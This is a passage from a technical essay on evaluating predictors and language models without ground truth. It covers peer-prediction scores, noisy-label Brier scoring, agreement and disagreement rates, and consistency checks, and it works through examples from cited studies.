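Some version of this problem is unavoidable for scores that don't use prior knowledge of how signals are distributed. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful score of this kind can always give honest reporting a strictly higher score than every relabelling. Two different situations can produce identical reports. In one, most products are good and buyers report honestly. In the other, most products are bad and all the buyers swap the labels. A score that depends only on the reports must be the same in both.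 Honest reports in the second situation would likewise match swapped reports in the first, so if honesty scores strictly higher than swapping in one situation, it scores strictly lower in the other.

Shnayder and colleagues doubt that relabelling is a practical concern, because people would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing. Kong and Schoenebeck find it unnatural, risky and no less work than telling the truth. These are good reasons why people won't choose to swap labels, but they don't apply to a model that overlooks the "not" in a question or an evaluation script that mixes up two columns. If the mistake is systematic, an information score can give full marks to answers that are almost always wrong.

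A scorer with a little outside knowledge can tell truthful answers from reversed ones. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme gives a negative score to a single predictor with reversed answers as long as the peers' answers are the right way round, but it can't detect a reversal by everyone. Miller and colleagues' method goes further by assuming that the scorer knows how buyers' experiences are related. In their product example with the logarithmic rule, an honest buyer scores −0.63 on average, a buyer who always says "good" scores −0.66, and one who reverses every report scores −0.70. The method in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) can tell a set of truthful forecasts from the same set reversed if the scorer knows only which answer is more common across all the questions, such as whether most of the studies in a journal would replicate.

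Relabelling doesn't change mutual information, and for probabilities this covers much more than reversed answers. If a predictor outputs 74% whenever it should output 90%, and makes a similar one-to-one change to every other forecast, its forecasts carry exactly as much information as accurate ones. Mutual information therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time.

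### Honest forecasts against a noisy label

Someone evaluating a non-strategic predictor still needs to consider a score's incentive properties as well as the data-processing inequality, because a score that doesn't reward honesty can also rank honest predictors in the wrong order.

Suppose an evaluator grades a model's probabilities by the Brier rule, using a peer's verdict in place of the outcome. The peer gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whichever answer is right. Take events that really have a 90% chance of happening. The peer says "yes" to such an event with probability

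0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

By the formula for the expected penalty in the first section, a forecast of *r* has an expected loss of 0.74 × 0.26 + (*r* − 0.74)². The loss is lowest, at 0.192, for a forecast of 74%. The accurate forecast of 90% has a loss of 0.218, and any forecast between 58% and 90% has a lower one. For example, a model that gives these events a 60% chance is badly underconfident, but its loss is only 0.212.

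Neither model chooses its forecasts to raise its score. They were built differently, and the score ranks the worse one higher. The Brier rule is still proper for forecasts of what the peer will report, but not for forecasts of the event.

Meteorologists face this problem when scoring weather forecasts, because their instruments are imperfect. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, notes that proper scoring rules reward good forecasts of the observation rather than of the truth, so they can favour forecasters who are worse at predicting the truth. Scores can also hide real changes in performance if the quality of the observations changes. In the example above, if the peer's error rate fell from 20% to 10%, the accurate model's loss would drop from 0.218 to 0.154 without any change in its forecasts.

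Ferro proposes error-corrected scores that estimate what a forecast would have scored against the truth. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies them to AI weather models, a clear case of non-strategic predictors. Because two reference datasets disagree about the weather that occurred, the comparison treats each in turn as the truth and the other as imperfect observations. Liu and colleagues' surrogate scoring rules make a similar correction for peers' reports, after estimating how often the peers are wrong.

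Evaluators usually want a ranking, and a distorted score may still rank predictors correctly. It does so for plain yes-or-no answers when the peer's errors are unrelated to the predictor's. If the peer is right 80% of the time, a predictor with accuracy *a* agrees with it at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6*a*, which rises with accuracy.

It can also be right for probabilities, if all the forecasters are calibrated. Let *e* be the peer's error rate. Against the truth, a calibrated forecast of *r* has an expected loss of 0.25 − (*r* − 0.5)². Against the peer's verdict, the loss is

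0.25 − (1 − 4*e*)(*r* − 0.5)².

With an error rate of 20%, the multiplier is 0.2, so differences between forecasters shrink to a fifth of their size, but the ranking stays the same. The noisy score is therefore statistically valid over the set of calibrated forecasters, but it may not be valid if the set also includes underconfident or overconfident ones.

At an error rate of 25%, the multiplier is zero and every calibrated forecaster gets the same expected score. Above 25%, the order reverses. If the peer is wrong 30% of the time, the uncorrected Brier rule gives a perfectly accurate forecast of 90% an expected loss of 0.282, while a forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to everything has a lower loss of 0.25. The peer's verdicts are still informative at this error rate, and simply counting agreements with them would favour the more accurate of two yes-or-no predictors.

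### The condition that remains

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way. Their argument is about how to choose a measure of forecasting skill, so it applies to a computer model as much as to a paid expert. An improper score rates a wrong probability above the right one for some events.

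For scores without ground truth, the corresponding condition is that a forecast's expected score, given the peers' actual reports, is best when the forecast equals the event's true probability. This is the incentive-compatibility inequality with the true probability in place of the respondent's belief. It must hold whenever the predictors being compared may be miscalibrated, which is normally the case because nobody can directly check calibration on questions without answers.

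The condition is stricter in one respect than what an incentive proof requires. A respondent decides what to report using her beliefs about her peers, so a proof can assume that everyone shares the same beliefs. A measurement depends on how peers' reports actually relate to the truth. If an evaluator corrects for an error rate of 10% when the real rate is 20%, respondents who share that mistaken belief will be honest, but the scores will still favour underconfident models.

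Liu and colleagues treat incentive compatibility and the measurement of accuracy as separate design goals. For the second, they require the expected score to be an increasing function of what a proper scoring rule would have given against the truth. A score that meets this requirement also satisfies the inequality above, because a proper rule's expected score is highest at the true probability. But a score can satisfy the inequality without meeting the requirement. Mutual information is dominantly truthful, the only grade in the table that holds whatever the peers do, yet it gives the same score to the model that predicts 90% and the model that predicts 74%.

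## When does a score without ground truth rise with accuracy?

A score that misranks some forecasts may still rise with accuracy across the models someone wants to compare. That depends on how often the peers are right, whether their errors are related to the models' errors, and how many questions there are. The simplest case is a score for plain agreement with one peer on yes-or-no questions.

### Agreement with an independent peer

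Suppose a model is right with probability *p* and a peer with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *p*(2*q* − 1).

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses the left-hand side as a baseline for how often two unrelated models should agree. The right-hand side shows that agreement is linear in the model's accuracy, with slope 2*q* − 1. If the peer is right 70% of the time, a model with 80% accuracy agrees with it on 62% of questions, and a model with 60% accuracy agrees with it on 54%. Agreement ranks the two models correctly, but the 20-point gap in accuracy becomes an 8-point gap in agreement.

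If the peer only guesses, the slope is zero. If it is right 40% of the time, the slope is negative. Of the same two models, the better one then agrees with the peer on 44% of questions and the worse one on 48%, so the worse one scores higher. The slope can also be negative on part of a question set even if the peer is accurate overall. Suppose a peer is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, where a common misconception misleads it. Its overall accuracy is 76%. If a model improves from 20% to 80% on the misleading questions, its overall accuracy rises by 12 points, but its agreement with the peer falls by about 7 points.

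With more than two options, the score can still rise with accuracy when the peer is less than 50% accurate, because two wrong answers often differ. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, the peer only has to be more accurate than random guessing, which is 25% accurate on a question with four options. If everyone who errs picks the same wrong option, the peer has to be more than 50% accurate, as with two options.

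### Working out how good the peers are

An evaluator without ground truth doesn't know *q*, but can work it out from how often three models with independent errors agree. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and models A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. By the agreement formula, each is the product of two models' values of 2*p* − 1. Multiplying the two numbers that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of A's value. So A's value is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 60% for C.

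Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, prove a more general version. They use balanced accuracy, *π*, which is the average of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose answer is "no". If we code the answers as +1 and −1, the covariance between models *i* and *j* is

(2*π*ᵢ − 1)(2*π*ⱼ − 1)(1 − *b*²),

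where *b* is the share of true "yes" answers minus the share of true "no" answers. The last factor is the same for every pair, so one can rank the models without knowing it. It still affects how easy the ranking is. If 95% of questions resolve to "no", the factor is 0.19, and the covariances shrink to about a fifth of their size.

*Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) shows how to estimate *b* as well, and therefore each model's accuracy on both kinds of question. The estimation error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of questions.

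The relabelling problem from the previous section also applies here, because A's value could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates as 90%, 80% and 60%. Both papers resolve this by assuming that most of the models are more accurate than chance.

### When a model copies its peer

Independence is usually the least likely of these assumptions to hold. If the peer is right 70% of the time, an independent model that is right 90% of the time agrees with it on 66% of questions, while a copy of the peer agrees on 100%. The copy gets the top score despite being 20 points less accurate. The score therefore rewards consensus even when no model has been trained on it.

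Partial copying is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a model copies the peer on one question in five and answers the rest independently, with 70% accuracy on both. It agrees with the peer on 66.4% of questions, slightly more often than the model that is right 90% of the time.

Language models can make the same errors without copying each other, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models on HELM, a public collection of benchmark results, are both wrong, they give the same answer about 60% of the time. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time.

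Goel and colleagues had language models judge other models' answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41%. Across all nine judges, models that were more similar to the judge got higher marks, even after controlling for accuracy. More accurate models also got higher marks, so the scores reflected both accuracy and similarity to the judge.

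Correcting for similarity generally requires ground truth. Goel and colleagues measure similarity by comparing how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Anyone can observe the first rate, but calculating the second requires knowing the models' accuracies. Two models that agree on 82% of questions might be independent and each right 90% of the time, or each right only 70% of the time, with one copying the other on more than half of the questions.

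Having four or more models helps somewhat, because independence then implies relations between the pairwise covariances that an evaluator can check. Parisi and colleagues show that a group of models colluding on a false target violates these relations. But if all the models take their answers from the same faulty source, the covariances have the same structure as those of independent models, and the method ranks the models by how faithfully they reproduce the source.

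### How many questions a comparison needs

Even if a score rises with accuracy on average, the better model can come out behind on a particular set of questions. Suppose two models' scores differ by 0.02 per question on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 1. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level, one needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.02² = 19,600 questions.

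The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The calculation subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and uses the standard deviation of these paired differences. Evan Miller recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) because models tend to do badly on the same questions, so the subtraction cancels some of the noise.

A standard deviation of 1 is realistic for some scores. Under the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme, each comparison gives −1, 0 or 1 points, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation close to 1 if the scores are unrelated. For plain agreement, the standard deviation of the difference is smaller. It is about 0.5 if the two models answer a quarter of yes-or-no questions differently, and 4,900 questions are then enough to detect a gap of 0.02.

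Comparing two models takes many more questions when an imperfect peer replaces ground truth. Whenever the models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right and exactly one agrees with the peer. The noise is therefore about the same with or without ground truth, but the expected gap between the models' scores shrinks by the factor 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the probability that the peer is right. If the models differ by five points in accuracy, about 780 questions with known answers are enough to tell them apart. With a peer that is right 70% of the time, it takes 4,900 questions, and with one that is right 60% of the time, it takes 19,600.

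A truthfulness guarantee doesn't cover any of this, because it only compares expected scores. It holds no matter how many ratings are needed to detect the difference. In the product-rating example from the first section, honesty earns 0.024 more per rating than always saying "good", but the standard deviation of that difference is about 0.23, so it would take almost 700 ratings to tell the two buyers apart reliably.

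Even more questions are needed when the questions are related. Miller recalculated standard errors for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to match the precision of unrelated ones. Forecasting questions about the same election are similarly related. These problems affect ordinary benchmarks too. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of language models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not statistically significant.

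### Four claims behind one correlation

A reported correlation between a score and accuracy can support very different claims. The table lists four, each with the comparison on questions with known answers that is needed to support it.

| Claim | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The score ranks models. | Each model's average score and its accuracy |
| The score ranks one model's answers. | The scores of the model's right answers and those of its wrong answers |
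| The score measures calibration. | The score and the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happen |
| The score estimates accuracy itself. | The estimated and the actual percentage of right answers |

An independent peer that is right 70% of the time ranks models perfectly, given enough questions, but is much less useful for deciding which of one model's answers to trust. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The peer agrees with 70% of the model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.70 however accurate the model is. If the model is right 90% of the time, it is still right on 79% of the questions where the peer disagrees with it.

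*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) tests this second claim. The score measures how unlikely the words of one model's answer are under a second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, its average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. That makes the score useful for flagging doubtful answers, but it doesn't show that the score would rank different models correctly.

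Agreement between yes-or-no answers can't measure the calibration of a model's forecasts, because it ignores the stated probabilities. One could instead treat agreement within a panel of models as a confidence level, but the same level of agreement can mean different accuracy in different subjects. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) found that when four models gave the same answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Liu also found that repeated answers from one model gave a better calibrated confidence level than a panel of different models with the same individual accuracy, but the panel's majority answer was right more often.

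Estimating accuracy itself requires the most knowledge. A model that agrees with the peer 62% of the time is 80% accurate if the peer is right 70% of the time. An evaluator who thinks the peer is right 80% of the time would estimate the model's accuracy at 70%. The same mistake would not change the ranking of independent models.

The meaning of a correlation also depends on what its points represent. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and accuracy when three language models infer people's ethnicity from their names. Each of the eight points is a different population, with the same three models throughout, so the result can help a researcher decide which populations the method will work for, but not which model is best. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*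 (2026), each point is a combination of a model and a reasoning mode, so the correlation does concern how systems rank.

### Ranking only the strong models

A correlation also depends on how much the models differ. In *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025) had 24 language models judge pairs of answers written by other models. A judge gets a high consistency score if, for any two models, it nearly always prefers the same model's answers, whether or not they are better. Across the 24 judges, this score had a correlation of 0.91 with their Elo ratings, which come from people's votes on which model answers better.

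The judges fell into three clusters, and the correlations within them were 0.74 for the weakest, 0.76 for the middle group and 0.12 for the strongest. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the score detects broad differences but can't yet distinguish among the best models.

Some of this drop would occur with no change in the score, because a correlation falls when the models' ratings are less spread out. A correlation of 0.91 means that 83% of the variance in one quantity goes with the other, and 17% is noise. Suppose we keep only models whose ratings have a third of the original spread. The variance that goes with the rating falls to a ninth, from 83 units to about 9, while the noise stays at 17 units. The correlation then falls to 0.59.

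The top cluster's correlation of 0.12 is lower still, but very uncertain. The clusters contain eight models on average, and with eight models that measurement is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.8. Someone choosing between the best few models therefore can't rely on either figure, and needs a test with many models of that strength or many questions on which those models differ.

### Disagreement between copies of a model

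Another approach estimates a model's error rate from how often it disagrees with a second network of the same design. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed in their random starting values, the order of the training data, or the data itself. Each pair then classified new, unlabeled images. Two networks that each have an error rate of *ε* could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 2*ε* of the images, but in practice the pairs disagreed on about *ε*.

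On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, networks with different training data and starting values had an average error of 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8% of the images. Networks that differed only in the order of the training data had an error of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2%. The second result is surprising because one might expect networks trained on the same images to make nearly the same mistakes.

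Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the collection of copies is calibrated. For two classes, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take all the images that a fraction *q* of the copies call a cat and the rest call a dog. Calibration means that a fraction *q* of these images really are cats.
2. Two randomly chosen copies disagree on such an image with probability *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).
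3. A randomly chosen copy is wrong on a fraction 1 − *q* of the cats and a fraction *q* of the dogs. Its error rate is therefore *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q*, which is the same number.

With perfect calibration, the true label behaves like the answer of one more copy, so two copies disagree as often as a single copy is wrong on average. If 90% of the copies say "cat" and the rest say "dog", for example, both rates are 18%. With imperfect calibration, the gap between the disagreement and error rates is at most the calibration error summed over all classes. In the two CIFAR-10 comparisons, this limit was 0.044 and 0.101, well above the actual gaps of 0.012 and 0.033.

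This result conflicts with the assumption behind the agreement formula. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions would disagree on 18% of them if their errors were independent. For disagreement to equal error, each model must also be wrong on half of the questions that the other gets wrong. So when two equally accurate copies disagree on 18% of questions, their error rate could be 10% (if their errors are independent) or 18% (if disagreement equals error), and the disagreement rate alone doesn't determine which.

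Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the theorem is close to a restatement of its assumption. The disagreement rate is the error rate that the collection of copies predicts for itself, and this kind of calibration makes predicted and actual error equal almost by definition. They also call the method circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the labels the method was meant to replace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper.

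Kirsch and Gal found that calibration on labelled data often doesn't carry over to other data. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 images and on a set that included pictures from another source. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on the second set. Error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical pattern may be more robust than the theory offered to explain it. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the same equality in a different way but also assumes perfect calibration.

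Later researchers have used disagreement to calculate upper limits on error, and these can fail too. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) compares three such limits. On pixelated CIFAR-10 images, one limit was 28%, but the actual error was 32%. On a set that included images altered to defeat the method, all three limits were between 15% and 29%, but the actual error was 36%.

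Someone can always check an image classifier's accuracy by labeling a few hundred pictures. The developers of a world model can measure its calibration on questions that have resolved, but they would have to assume that this calibration carries over to an unresolved question such as the origin of COVID-19.

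## Do incentive guarantees predict which scores track accuracy in practice?

The experiments that allow a comparison suggest that incentive guarantees mostly don't predict which scores track accuracy. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, applied scores with very different guarantees to the same reports, and the two that measured quality best had no truthful equilibrium. The property they tested, which they call *measurement integrity*, concerns the scores that respondents actually receive, whereas truthfulness guarantees concern averages. For example, a student whose work deserves a B has reason to complain if she gets an A with 80% probability and an F with 20%, even though the average is about right.

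### Grading the graders

Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated students who grade each other's work. In each semester, 500 students hand in assignments, and each student grades four classmates' submissions on a scale from 0 to 10. Some graders are too generous or too strict, and some read more carefully than others. The simulation contains every submission's true grade, so one can measure a grader's quality by the squared distance between the grades she gives and the true ones. The scores use only the students' grades. They ran 50 semesters for each course length from 1 to 15 assignments.

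All the simulated students report exactly what they observe, so they are non-strategic predictors. Burrell and Schoenebeck wanted to measure quality separately from manipulation, which they tested in other simulations.

They compared scores with quality in several ways. The AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the previous section, measures how well a score separates the better half of the class from the worse half. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of graders that the score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly, so a value of 0.6 means it ranks 80% of the pairs correctly. Pearson's correlation is the most demanding, since it reaches 1 only if the scores and errors lie on a straight line.

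Burrell and Schoenebeck then repeated the comparison on nearly 11,000 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The same five scores ranked graders best in the simulation and in the real course. The table shows each score's guarantee, using the grades of truthfulness introduced earlier, and whether the score was among those five.

| Score | Guarantee | Among the five best? |
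|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average grade | None | Yes |
| Distance from an estimated true grade, corrected for graders' biases | None | Yes |
| Plain agreement | Truthful, under a strong assumption | Yes |
| Agreement, with more points for rare grades | An equilibrium that allows some misreports | No |
| Four information scores estimated by counting | Approximately strongly truthful | None of the four |
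| Four information scores based on a model of the graders | Approximately strongly truthful | Two of the four |

The guarantee for plain agreement assumes that each grader thinks a peer will most likely give the same grade she does. The disappointed buyer in Miller and colleagues' example violates this assumption, because she expects the next buyer to be satisfied. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated peer prediction on three million assessments from edX's online courses. Burrell and Schoenebeck cite their finding that real graders are likely to violate the assumption too, especially when there are many possible grades.

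Yuqing Kong's determinant-based score is dominantly truthful, the highest grade of guarantee, but it is missing from the table because it gave every simulated student zero. It counts how often two graders gave each pair of grades, arranges the counts in a square matrix and calculates the determinant. With 11 possible grades and at most four shared submissions, most rows contain only zeros, so the determinant is always zero. Burrell and Schoenebeck tried reducing the grades to "below average" and "at least average" and having groups of four students grade the same submissions. Students then received different scores, but the scores still didn't measure quality particularly well.

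The real course has a weakness as a test because Burrell and Schoenebeck treated students' final grades as the truth. Instructors set some of these grades, but an algorithm calculated others partly from the same peer grades, which favours scores based on consensus. That bias can't explain the simulation results, because the true grades in the simulation don't depend on the graders.

### Why distance from the average worked

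When graders are honest and make independent errors, their average is a good estimate of the true grade. The score then has almost the same form as the measure of quality. Suppose a grader's mean squared error is *v* and those of the other three graders of a submission are *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃. Her distance from the average of all four grades is three quarters of her own error minus a quarter of the sum of the others' errors. If the errors average out to zero across graders, the expected squared distance is

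(9/16)*v* + (1/16)(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃).

The first term rises in proportion to her own error. The second depends on which classmates grade the same submissions, and with random assignment it averages out over a semester. For example, if her peers have a mean squared error of 2, her expected penalty is 0.94 if her own is 1 and 2.06 if it is 3. This agrees with the near-perfect Pearson correlation that Burrell and Schoenebeck found in long simulated courses.

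The argument fails if graders share an error. Suppose three of the four overrate a submission by one point because it is neatly typeset, and the fourth gives the correct grade. The average is then 0.75 points too high, so the accurate grader receives a penalty of 0.56 and the other three receive 0.06 each. Burrell and Schoenebeck mention that students might learn to grade superficial features such as typing errors but leave this out of their simulation. The simplest score's success there therefore doesn't extend to language models that share misconceptions.

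The generic peer prediction scores did poorly for reasons that have little to do with honesty. Burrell and Schoenebeck point to their need for large amounts of data and the high variance of their rewards. The information scores measure how informative a pair of grades is by estimating how much more often graders give that pair to the same submission than to different ones. There are 121 possible pairs, but a single assignment in the Northwestern course produced only about 120 to 255 grades. Like the Dasgupta–Ghosh scheme, the scores subtract points when grades on different submissions match, and choosing those submissions at random adds noise to the scores.

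### The cost in manipulability

When a score is based on distance from the average, a grader can raise hers by misreporting. If she thinks a submission deserves a 10 and knows that the class average is 7, she should expect her peers to give it less than 10, and she can get closer to their grades by reporting 8 or 9. Burrell and Schoenebeck tested this *hedging*, and several other strategies, by switching one honest student in a class of 100 to the strategy and recording how her rank changed. Hedging improved her rank under both distance-based scores, however many classmates were also hedging. Giving everyone a 10 also improved her rank if enough classmates did the same.

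However, hedging makes the grades more accurate as well. In the simulation, true grades have a variance of 2.1, and a grader who bases her grade on the least information has a mean squared error of about 2.9. If she moves halfway to the class average, she halves her own error but adds half the gap between the true grade and the average. Her mean squared error falls to roughly

(2.9 + 2.1)/4 = 1.25,

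and rounding to whole grades adds only a little. Incentive theory counts this as a false report because it differs from what she observed. Someone who only wants accurate grades has no reason to discourage it. Part of the measured weakness to manipulation is therefore a reward for combining one's evidence sensibly with the base rate, which a good world model should do anyway. Giving everyone a 10 has no such excuse.

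Burrell and Schoenebeck eased the conflict between measurement and resistance to manipulation by building in some knowledge about grading, using a statistical model that Piech and colleagues had developed for online courses. In the model, each grader has a bias and a reliability. A program estimates the true grades, uses them to estimate each grader's bias and reliability, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. The information scores are then calculated using the probability of each pair of grades from the model's formula, instead of from counts of pairs. The formula treats a 7 and an 8 as near agreement even if that pair has never come up, whereas with counting this has to be learned from the data.

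The version based on ordinary mutual information did best. In the simulation, students almost never improved their average rank by switching from honesty to any of the tested strategies, and the score still measured quality better than plain agreement did. In the Northwestern data, the differences between the scores in third, fourth and fifth place were too small to order them reliably. The simple distance scores remained ahead at measuring quality.

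The choice of measure also affected the results. A related information score, based on the Hellinger distance, ranked the simulated graders well but had a much lower Pearson correlation because it occasionally gave a grader an extremely negative score. It would be suitable for identifying the best graders, but not for estimating how much better they are.

### An incentive property that does go with accuracy

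Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, found that incentives for effort are closely related to measurement. They assumed that workers honestly report whatever they find. A score motivates effort well if working harder raises the score by a lot compared with its random variation, a ratio they call *sensitivity*.

In Xu and colleagues' simplest example, a worker's quality equals her effort plus random variation with variance 1, and her score equals her quality plus noise with variance *σ*². The sensitivity and the correlation between quality and score are then both 1/√(1 + *σ*²), or 0.5 if the noise has a variance of 3. More noise makes good and bad work harder to tell apart and also weakens the reward for good work. They prove a more general version of this result for a large number of workers with normally distributed qualities and scores.

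Truthfulness guarantees, by contrast, don't account for noise. In the simulations, 50 workers labelled 500 items, with five workers per item and four possible labels. Xu and colleagues compared the scores with checking a random share of the labels against ground truth. When workers put in 60% of full effort, plain agreement was equivalent to checking more than 60% of the items. Several mutual-information scores with stronger guarantees were equivalent to checking slightly less than 50%, and the determinant-based score was again too noisy to do well.

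The bonus for rare answers, which did badly in peer grading, did as well as plain agreement here. Each worker labelled 50 items with four possible labels, so there was far more data per possible answer than in a class with 11 grades and four submissions per student. The same score, with the same guarantee, may therefore fail in one application and work in another.

### Consistency checks and Brier scores

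Consistency checks have no truthfulness guarantee, yet one of them correlated most strongly with forecasting accuracy in tests that Paleka and colleagues published in December 2024. They gave the checks to eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step, and compared the results with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. One set had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended.

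The table shows some of the correlations for the betting-based measure of inconsistency. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditional probabilities in a row | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Both of two events | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
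| Either of two events | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

One reason for the differences may be that an ignorant forecaster can pass some checks more easily than others. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything satisfies the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the conditional check, because the probability of both events happening should then be 50% of 50%, or 25%, and the forecaster answers 50%. This forecaster fails only three of the ten checks: the two conditional checks in the table and one on splitting "*P* or *Q*" into separate cases. On the news questions, these three had the highest correlations with accuracy. The pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites, where the check on separate cases had a correlation of only 0.20.

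The correlations are also uncertain. If they are calculated from a dozen forecasters, a measured −0.36 is compatible with true values from about −0.77 to 0.27, so the negation check may be uninformative on the news questions. For 0.92, the range is about 0.73 to 0.98, which is too optimistic because 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations across both question sets and two measures of inconsistency. The conditional check's 0.71 on the news questions is better evidence that the check measures something real.

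Some of the correlation must come from general ability, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting, and found correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets. The ten checks combined correlated with Brier scores only slightly more strongly than MMLU did, although the conditional check correlated much more strongly.

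Consistency can fail to track accuracy on other kinds of questions. Raj and colleagues (2023), cited by Paleka and colleagues, found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model that has firmly learned a misconception will give the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

All the forecasters in the December 2024 study were models of that year, and Paleka and colleagues say they can't guarantee the same trends for later ones. Their benchmark applies the checks to questions that resolve in 2028, so there are no Brier scores to compare against. Before using it for a current model, a developer should repeat the comparison with current models on resolved questions. Even then, the result would apply only to models that weren't deliberately made more consistent, since doing that didn't reliably make forecasters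 more accurate.

### Consistent judges

The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues also used a score without any guarantee. In that study, the correlation between judges' consistency and their Elo ratings fell from 0.91 overall to 0.12 among the strongest models. If a judge prefers one of two models in a share *p* of their contests, its consistency for that pair is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 if the judge splits its votes evenly, 0.64 if it prefers the same model 90% of the time, and 1 if it always prefers the same model. A judge that always chose the longer answer would get a high score whenever one model reliably wrote more than the other.

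The score could still separate strong models from weak ones because the weak judges' choices were closer to random. Each pair of models met in about 20 contests, so a judge choosing at random would have a consistency of about 0.05. The 24 judges scored between 0.09 and 0.26.

Consistency predicted a judge's Elo rating with an average error of 35 points. Ratings ranged over 307 points, so this is good enough for a rough ranking, but not for ordering the third- through ninth-best judges, which were within 29 points of each other. The most consistent judge, Llama 3.1 405B, was sixth by Elo rating. Elo ratings reflect which answers people prefer, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't have shown that consistent judges are accurate.

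Most of the overall correlation that Ramaswamy and colleagues found came from the ten pairs of models with the largest differences in Elo rating, which gave a correlation of 0.88 on their own. Good judges find these pairs easy to decide and bad judges find them hard, whereas all judges split their votes almost evenly between equally good models. An evaluator can therefore use only unequal pairs, but needs ratings from another source to find them.

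### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a score that does have a truthfulness guarantee on written answers by language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer twice, first from the question alone and then with another participant's answer in view. The score of the participant whose answer served as the clue is

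log *P*(target's answer | clue) − log *P*(target's answer),

averaged over the targets and experts. If the clue raises the probability of the target's answer from 10% to 40%, it earns log 4, or about 1.39. With accurate probabilities, the average of this quantity over many questions is the mutual information between the two answers. Despite the name, the expert can be a much weaker model than the participants.

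Their first theorem says that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more, if all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem, for a slightly modified score, allows different beliefs if there are enough participants and experts. With high probability, nobody can then gain more than *ε* by lying if there are at least

(16*K*/*ε*) × log(*K*/*ε* + *A*/*δ*)

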